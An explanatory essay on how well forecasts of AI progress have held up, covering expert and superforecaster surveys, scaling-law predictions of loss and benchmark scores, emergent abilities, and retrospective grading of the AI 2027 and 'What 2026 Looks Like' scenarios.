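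The Olympiad result also settled a disagreement between two prominent writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano expected AI to progress fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. In public discussions that began in late 2021, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

Yudkowsky was closer, but he gave the result only about twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had considered them equally good judges of the question should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. If no system had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. One event that both considered unlikely can't settle a broad disagreement about the shape of AI progress.

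### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest opened a survey in which 421 people made forecasts about AI in 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the results. The table's starting values for the benchmarks include results that OpenAI announced for its o3 model while the survey was open.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
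| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |
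| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to "high" | medium | 30% chance | yes |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to "medium" | low | 60% chance | yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to "medium" | low | 65% chance | yes |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The worst error was on Cybench, where the forecasters expected a rise of 27 points and scores rose by 47. Based on the reasons some of them gave, Epoch AI suggests that they relied on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend, and that they overestimated how reluctant developers would be to publish high scores in cybersecurity. Those whose forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high argued, sensibly, that developers were optimising for the benchmark and that scores on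 many earlier benchmarks had risen quickly through the middle of the range.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting value from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the corrected starting value. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8, so the forecast would still have been well short.

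Respondents did no better than chance on the three risk levels that could be scored, with Brier scores of 0.49, 0.16 and 0.12, for an average of 0.26. Three questions are too few to show much, but the largest error was on the biological risk level, the danger that developers most need to anticipate. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise new biological threats, but the level also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training, which they underestimated. The question was resolved by OpenAI's own classification of its models, so a forecaster who was right about the models' abilities could have scored worse for misjudging the company's caution.

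Experts in biology and biosecurity made a similar mistake in a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. They estimated when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Their typical answer was 2030, but a model had already reached that level. Showing forecasters current test results before they answer may therefore improve forecasts in this field, and would be easier than improving their judgement about distant years.

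AI Digest recruited its survey respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media, and they were an unusual group. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their good benchmark forecasts don't show that AI researchers in general would have done as well.

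### Forecasts for 2026, so far

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from a broader group. The group includes more than 300 experts, among them professors of computer science and economics, employees of AI companies and policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

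So far experts have been too cautious about benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The error is smaller than it sounds, because the section then had only 15 problems and the median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two. As a reader pointed out, GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models solved one each and three different problems between them.

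Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected eight hours by 2030, less than one and a half doublings above the Mythos figure.

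These early readings exaggerate how far the panel was wrong. For a question about the best result by the end of 2026, we can learn in May that a forecast was too low, but we can't learn that it was too high until the year is over. A midyear report on such questions will therefore show mostly underestimates, even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The forecasts of the time horizon may still prove far too low.

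The same caution applies to the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. She scored them in August, with much help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She judged that AI could already play a game such as Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old, could probably make a simple visual novel, and had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it was close to making a coherent four-minute video. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably done one, producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal, but it clearly could not yet organise a wedding.

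Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics and video about on schedule. The count of completed tasks doesn't show this on its own, because it was close to her forecast. Her probabilities implied that AI would achieve about five of the ten tasks by December, or about three by mid-August if they arrived evenly over the year, and she counted three, plus one that was ambiguous. Stronger evidence comes from her forecast of a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which already seemed clearly too low to her by early March. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports that AI's ability to program autonomously had improved faster over the preceding three to five months than the project's forecasters expected.

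AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. The survey accepted answers until January 25, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so it will provide another full year of forecasts made before that year's models came out. Most of its questions can't be properly scored until the year ends.

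### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. Their forecasts were too low for MATH and MMLU in 2022, for all four AI benchmarks in the persuasion tournament, for Cybench and revenue in 2025, and for LiveCodeBench Pro. Their forecasts were too high for the robustness of image classifiers, for computing power and research papers in the Metaculus tournament, and for SWE-bench Verified and public concern in 2025. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected about the right number of milestones, but AI progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics.

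Some of the underestimates come from how researchers design benchmarks. They usually choose tasks that current systems fail, and the best score on a fixed benchmark cannot fall. When the record on MATH was 6.9% and the crowd predicted 12.7%, the forecast could be at most about 6 points too high but up to 87 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, where the record was 71.7% and the crowd predicted 88%, the forecast could be up to 16 points too high but only 12 too low, and the crowd did overestimate. A forecaster can allow for this by giving a new benchmark's score a distribution with a long upper tail. One reader commenting on Steinhardt's first results gave the example of LAMBADA, a language benchmark whose best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

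Such a tail is a better remedy than making every forecast earlier. Predicting that all the milestones in the 2016 survey would arrive 1.2 times sooner would have worsened the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. Cotra's results in the 2025 survey also show why a general correction is risky. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record about a week after she answered. But she predicted revenue of $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. She still finished third. AI Futures Project staff who did well in the same survey lost the most ground to other forecasters by overestimating scores on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

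The size of the error also depends on the forecaster. A crowd that expected rapid progress in 2025 was roughly right about benchmarks, while a panel of established experts that expected slower progress in 2026 has already been wrong about some of them. The comparison is loose because the two groups answered different questions about different years, but it suggests that many experts still expect less progress over the next year than recent trends justify.

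### Experts against superforecasters

The persuasion tournament provides the best evidence that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters. Steinhardt had ranked forecasters similarly in 2023, before the questions resolved, placing Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind's forecasters last. He noticed that in the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although a model reached 50% in the summer of 2022, while the tournament was under way. They raised their forecasts in the second stage. Part of the experts' lead may therefore have come from hearing recent news sooner, and superforecasters could learn that news quickly from a good briefing.

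The experts' lead may also reflect optimism more than knowledge. A group that always expects faster change in its own field will beat a more cautious group when the field moves fast and do worse when it doesn't, as the climate results show. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether experts are better than superforecasters at predicting which AI capabilities will advance quickly and which slowly. The 2016 survey suggests that experts have some of this knowledge, since shuffling the dates made the score much worse, but no superforecasters answered it, so the two groups can't be compared.

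More recent forecasts show no consistent difference between experts and superforecasters. In LEAP's first months the two groups gave similar answers, and where they disagreed the experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress on some questions. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years before the experts', and their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. If AI keeps advancing quickly, the superforecasters may be more accurate in the next comparison. The tournament's results so far support combining many forecasts rather than choosing either group, because taking the median improved accuracy far more than switching groups did.

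### Does short-run accuracy support long-run views?

People often want to use accuracy on next year's benchmarks to decide whose view of AGI or catastrophe to believe. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as inaccurate ones.

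Luck in the accuracy scores may hide a weak correlation between accuracy and views of long-run risk. If four-fifths of the variation in those scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.13, and a sample of 169 people would often be too small to distinguish that from zero. Many of the resolved questions also had nothing to do with AI. So the result rules out a strong link between general short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk, but a modest link between accuracy on AI and views of AI remains possible.

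The AI Digest survey provides a more specific test, and it also found no clear link. Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. The crowd's accuracy on benchmarks does not show that its median date of 2030 for human-level machines is about right. Epoch AI points out that some people expect human-level AI late because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. They could therefore forecast every score correctly without changing their expected date.

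The outcome of a forecasting question helps decide between two long-run views only if those views gave it different probabilities. To find such questions, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, including a worried group who gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and sceptics who gave a 0.12% chance. According to the institute, the two groups worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 0.12% is about 1 to 830, so to bring a sceptic up to 20%, the answers would have to be about 200 times as likely if the worried group is right about AI as they would be if the sceptics are right.

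Few questions are likely to provide such strong evidence. In the persuasion tournament, for example, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. Both groups consider it far more likely that he won't, which would favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1.

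## How well have fitted models and detailed scenarios predicted capabilities?

Some forecasters try to rely less on judgement by fitting a formula to existing models and extending it to the next one, or by writing a detailed scenario of the coming years and comparing it with events. The formulas have predicted a language model's loss very accurately, but have predicted what the model can do much less accurately.

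### Predicting the loss before training

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. If it gives a probability of p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −log p, and developers average this over many tokens. The loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, an average loss of 2.7 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.7, or about 7%, for the correct token.

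A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the resources that go into training. The simplest kind uses only training compute, C:

L(C) = E + a/C^b

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by the same proportion.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations and measures losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, which is 0.8 times as much. If each further drop is 0.8 times the previous one, the remaining drops add up to 0.16 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 0.64, so the loss levels off at E = 2.34 − 0.64 = 1.70. A model trained with 10^25 operations is three more tenfold steps away, so its predicted loss is 1.70 + 0.64 × 0.8³ = 2.03. Training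 all three small models takes about a thousandth of the large model's compute.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third loss had been 2.35 instead of 2.34, the same calculation would predict a loss of 2.09 for the large model, so an error of 0.01 in the measurement becomes an error of 0.06 in the forecast. Developers therefore train more than three small models and fit a curve to all of them. They also have to keep the data and training method the same, because changing either can put the large model on a different curve.

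A more detailed version separates the number of parameters N, which are the adjustable values inside the model, from the number of training tokens D. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can use this formula to choose between a larger model and more data.

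The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

They also tried to predict GPT-4's coding ability on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The researchers extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast they published in detail, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. They reported that their forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on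 the easiest problems.

This method works only if every small model solves every problem at least occasionally, because zero has no logarithm. If a small model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, researchers need tens of thousands of attempts to measure its pass rate. If it never succeeds, they have nothing to extrapolate, so the method is least useful for abilities that small models lack entirely. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its result, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

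### Why a smooth loss can hide a jump in ability

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a rare skill barely affects it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a larger model goes from almost no skill to near mastery, raising the probability of those tokens from 1% to 99%. The average loss falls by log(99)/10,000, or about 0.0005, which is a twentieth of the measurement error in the example above.

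Test scores may improve unevenly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes a k-step task with probability p^k. The table shows how this probability changes when each model generation halves the error rate per step.

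| Generation | Success on one step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 88% | 47% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 94% | 69% |

A forecaster who saw only the first two generations' scores on the 30-step task, 0.1% and 4%, and extended them in a straight line would predict about 12% for the fourth generation. The true figure is 47%. A forecaster who measured single steps could do much better, but predicting 95% success per step instead of 97.5% would still make the forecast for the whole task 26 points too low. Real systems can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which makes the relationship between step success and task success even harder to predict.

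A pass mark has a similar effect. A model's answers might average 40 marks out of 100 in one generation, then 50, 60 and 70 in the next three, with a standard deviation of 5 each time. If the pass mark is 60, the share of answers that pass rises from almost none to 2%, then 50%, then 98%.

Multiple-choice tests cause a different problem, because the result depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives 5% to the correct option and 4% to the most tempting wrong one, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%. Its loss on the correct option is lower, at 2.3 instead of 3.0, but it picks the wrong answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) identified this dependence as a main reason why multiple-choice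 scores are hard to predict. Guessing adds to the difficulty, because when there are four options, every model without the skill scores about 25%, however close it is to acquiring it.

### Are sudden jumps real?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Many of their examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. On some of these tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If such jumps are a basic property of large models, forecasts based on small models will regularly miss them.

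In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in capability mostly come from the choice of score. If a test of adding long numbers requires an exact match, a model gets no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they counted wrong digits instead, the improvement was gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability.

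Forecasters should measure partial success wherever they can, but the jumps still matter to someone who needs the whole program to work. In the table above, success on the 30-step task rises from 4% to 47% in two generations. A smooth measure is also easier to find after a jump than before it, and some jumps remain even with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) used such scores and still found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level.

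### How often do task predictions succeed?

Forecasts of average performance across many tasks have been much more accurate than forecasts for single tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) extrapolated scores to models with ten times as much compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a hard subset of BIG-Bench and 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on single tasks partly cancel in an average, but this doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether a model will have a particular dangerous capability.

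Researchers have done better by predicting in two steps. They use compute to predict a model's loss on a task's correct answers, then use that loss to predict its score. In 2024, Meta's researchers used this approach for their largest Llama 3 model, extrapolating across four orders of magnitude of compute, and only slightly underestimated its score on a test of school science questions. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia et al., 2024) predicted the scores of two models from much smaller ones that together had used 1% as much compute. The predictions were within two points on four multiple-choice tasks and less accurate on four others.

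The cases above may be the favourable ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern completely. An accurate forecast on one task therefore gives limited assurance about the next, and to rely on such forecasts a developer would need to know in advance which tasks scale predictably.

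### Forecasting from release dates

Outsiders usually can't fit a scaling law to a company's next model, because companies no longer publish how much compute they use. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict the frontier (the best result any model has achieved by a given date) using only public information.

Each of the six methods predicts a benchmark score from either a model's training compute or its release date, using one of three routes. Developers often train small models on extra data to make them cheaper to run, so the compute-based methods replace each model's actual training compute with the smallest amount that would have produced the same loss under Hoffmann's formula.

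The direct route fits an S-shaped curve from the input to the score:

score = σ(ax + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

The curve rises slowly near 0%, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%. The other two routes use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from the input, then an S-curve to predict the score from that measure. One measure was the first principal component, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, it accounted for about 80% of the variation. The other measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A model with a lead of 100 Elo points over another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

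Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical errors (root mean square) for frontier models, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
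|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release dates did surprisingly well. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects both growing compute and better algorithms, whereas compute reflects only the first. A forecaster who starts from compute has to estimate algorithmic progress separately, as Ajeya Cotra did in her biological anchors model of when human-level AI might arrive. But release dates don't cause progress, so a method based on them will fail if investment or research slows down. The method also works only for frontier models. When used to estimate ability directly across all the models, the release date had the largest error of the four measures, presumably because developers keep releasing small models alongside their best ones.

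The backtest can't show much about which method is best, because few frontier models fell into each group and some test periods lasted only two months. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be noise. Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that goes from release date through Elo, although it came second, because nearly every frontier model has an Elo rating and many lack the benchmark results needed for PC-1.

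Pimpale and colleagues then used the method to forecast the performance of AI agents about a year ahead, which the backtest had not covered. AI agents are language models that act over many steps with software tools. Their measured performance depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting the best results from a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools and 62.2% with the best public set-up. The researchers therefore made a low forecast from their own simple set-up and a high one that added the best results on public leaderboards.

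The forecasts were for January 2026. The last column repeats the best results at the end of 2025, from the survey that Epoch AI helped analyse.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = strong human solution) | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

(Pimpale and colleagues also give rounder figures of 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified in their list of contributions.)

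The high forecast was 6 percentage points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 too low for Cybench. These errors are easier to compare in months, which can be estimated because the logarithm of the odds of success rises by about the same amount each month on the fitted curve. The high forecast for Cybench was 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December, so it would have reached 82% in about July. Models reached 82% at least six months earlier than that. On SWE-bench Verified, the curve would have passed 81% in about October 2025, so models reached that score up to three months late.

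By the same calculation, the RE-Bench result came about a year and a half early. This comparison is unfair to the forecast, which assumed little elicitation, while the result is the best anyone achieved. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The true date was inside the interval, but an interval of almost eight years would have been little help to anyone planning safeguards. A fair test of the low forecasts on the other two benchmarks would require running newer models with the same simple tools.

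Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them almost entirely to models that predate reasoning models. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), adds that some of the team considered the estimates too conservative. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and probably for RE-Bench, but not for SWE-bench Verified. One possible reason for the exception is that the fitted curve assumes scores will eventually approach 100%, but scores level off sooner if a benchmark contains problems that no correct program can pass.

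On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the formula's high forecasts were within four points of the AI Digest survey medians, so its errors were nearly the same as the survey's. The formula's advantage is that anyone can see which assumptions produced the errors and rerun it with new data.

### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

Unlike a fitted curve, which predicts a few numbers, a scenario describes many developments that might unfold together. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates programming early in 2027 and then uses its AI systems to speed up its research. By the end of that year it has AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

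In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan asked how literally readers should take the story. Lifland, one of its writers, replied that the team had tried to make the main points, including the timing, match what it considered most likely, then added details it knew were individually unlikely. The 2027 date was somewhat early for the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median forecast had moved later while they were writing. Moving the whole story to 2028 would have taken a great deal of work.

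A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains 20 independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1%. Always choosing the most likely event doesn't solve this. As Lifland pointed out, if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer using this method will never include it. Over two years, though, the chance that it happens at least once is 52%.

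Most statements in a scenario also come without probabilities, so the Brier and log scores don't apply. Instead, the AI Futures Project measures how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. If events take nine months to get as far as the scenario did in six, the pace is 67%. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% and rates most of the qualitative predictions as on schedule.

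| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The project preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power didn't dominate, and this gave 58% to 66%. That is sensible because the main uncertainty is what a given amount of compute will achieve, but a reader who sees only "65%" can't tell that an equally simple method gives 84%.

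The time-horizon forecast is also difficult to grade. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published with the scenario. That curve contained an error, so whether the prediction was on schedule depends on whether it is graded by the published curve or by the model's forecast. A track record should use the published curve.

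The AI Futures Project uses the pace of progress as a separate forecasting method. If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the period from automated programming to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, the project revised the period to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

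In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as its working figure. At 75%, AI would become good enough in mid-2027 that the leading company would sooner give up its human programmers than the AI. At 60%, this would happen in early 2028. The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that progress sped up, because the two grades cover different predictions. The project had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where the result was disappointing, and its predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it makes the grade less useful as a record of accuracy.

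By then there were also clearer misses. In the story, China has combined its AI companies into a national effort by mid-2026, but the project found no sign of this. It also judged that the leading companies' security was weaker than in the story. The story's largest numerical error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, although the project wondered whether it had chosen a poor survey to measure this.

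### Can forecasters grade themselves?

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% gives too little weight to the most important prediction, that AI will speed up AI research. The later part of *AI 2027* depends on this effect, which the project calls uplift, and the project had given itself only 17% on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this figure is low mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. It did so after a METR trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025.

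An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a scenario has AI speeding up research by 30% at the start and 60% a year later. Its writers then conclude that the true figures were 5% and 35%. Uplift grew by 30 points, as predicted, but someone who measures from the scenario's starting point compares 35% with 30% and sees growth of only 5 points, or 17% of the predicted growth.

So uplift may have been growing at about the expected rate from a lower level. The critic still has a point, because a lower level means that AI contributes less to research now, which delays everything that depends on that contribution. Nobody can observe uplift directly either, so on the most important prediction the forecasters are comparing one of their own estimates with another. But their revision lowered their grade, so it is hard to accuse them of grading themselves too generously.

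A single grade can be unstable, as the one for valuation was. The project put valuation at 44% of the predicted pace early in 2026 and about on schedule a few months later. A private company's official valuation changes mainly when it raises money, so the grade depends partly on whether it is given before or after a funding round.

Qualitative predictions are easier to grade generously. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would frequently update their models rather than ever finish them, and the project counted more frequent releases as a success for this prediction. One reader had taken it to mean retraining every day or week on the latest news, and would have given it a B or B minus. The State of AI Report (2026), which has graded its own yearly predictions since 2018, warns readers to treat its partial successes with suspicion. It counted two of its ten forecasts from 2025 as hits, five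 as partial and three as misses. Its success rate is 20% if the partial ones count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

Outsiders have also graded *AI 2027*, some more harshly and some more generously than the project itself. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) criticized progress on agents when only about 13% of the time to the story's decisive breakthrough had passed. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) was more favorable, and counted a SWE-bench Verified score of 82% in late September 2025 as only three points short and one month late. It also credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August, while the AI Futures Project used 74.5% for the same model. Developers often publish several scores for one model, based on different numbers of attempts, and *AI 2027* had not specified which kind would count.

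Grading *AI 2027* fairly would still not settle how much its first two years can support the rest of the scenario. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts observed that it combines two stories, one in which existing trends continue until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly transforms everything. The blog's writer similarly said that people who expect explosive change and people who expect slower, messier change make much the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland partly disagreed, expecting useful evidence to appear earlier.

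The AI Futures Project has also checked its dates with a mathematical model. In 2026 it extrapolated from time horizons, uplift and company revenue, and all three gave similar dates for automated programming, which it found somewhat encouraging. The three are less independent than they look, since all of them depend on the same few AI models and the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simplified version before he set his inputs for uplift. His experience with the model behind *AI 2027* supports treating such outputs with caution. That model gave December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but he kept his forecast of 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model, and he now thinks 2030 was the better forecast.

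### "What 2026 Looks Like"

*AI 2027* received much of its attention because of an earlier scenario. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes each year from 2022 to 2026. An outside reader graded its first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Incorrect |
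|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

In total, 19 of the 35 predictions were correct and seven were clearly wrong. (The reader's own totals for the last two columns are each one too low.) Accuracy was lower for predictions about later years, falling from seven out of nine in the first year to seven out of 16 in the third, although the numbers are small.

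Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had expected that by 2023 training runs would cost more than $100 million and bring in enough revenue to pay for themselves. He also predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China, but for 2024, and they came in 2022. For 2025, he predicted that developers would lose interest in just making models bigger and would instead have them work longer before answering, with several copies dividing up the work. This resembles both reasoning models and today's agents. A curve fitted to the models of 2021 could not have included that change, and Pimpale and colleagues' curve mostly left it out four years later.

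Other predictions failed. Kokotajlo expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate worlds for different political groups. He thought new chip factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, but most were late and the shortage got worse. He was roughly right about when useful agents would appear, but he expected developers to make them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Agents came instead from training on mathematics, programming and web research. AI reached a good human standard at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than in his story.

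Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Kokotajlo had got everything right, then listed several exceptions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, so some were likely to be right by luck, and readers went back to Kokotajlo's essay because it had turned out well. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky to get so many of the years right.

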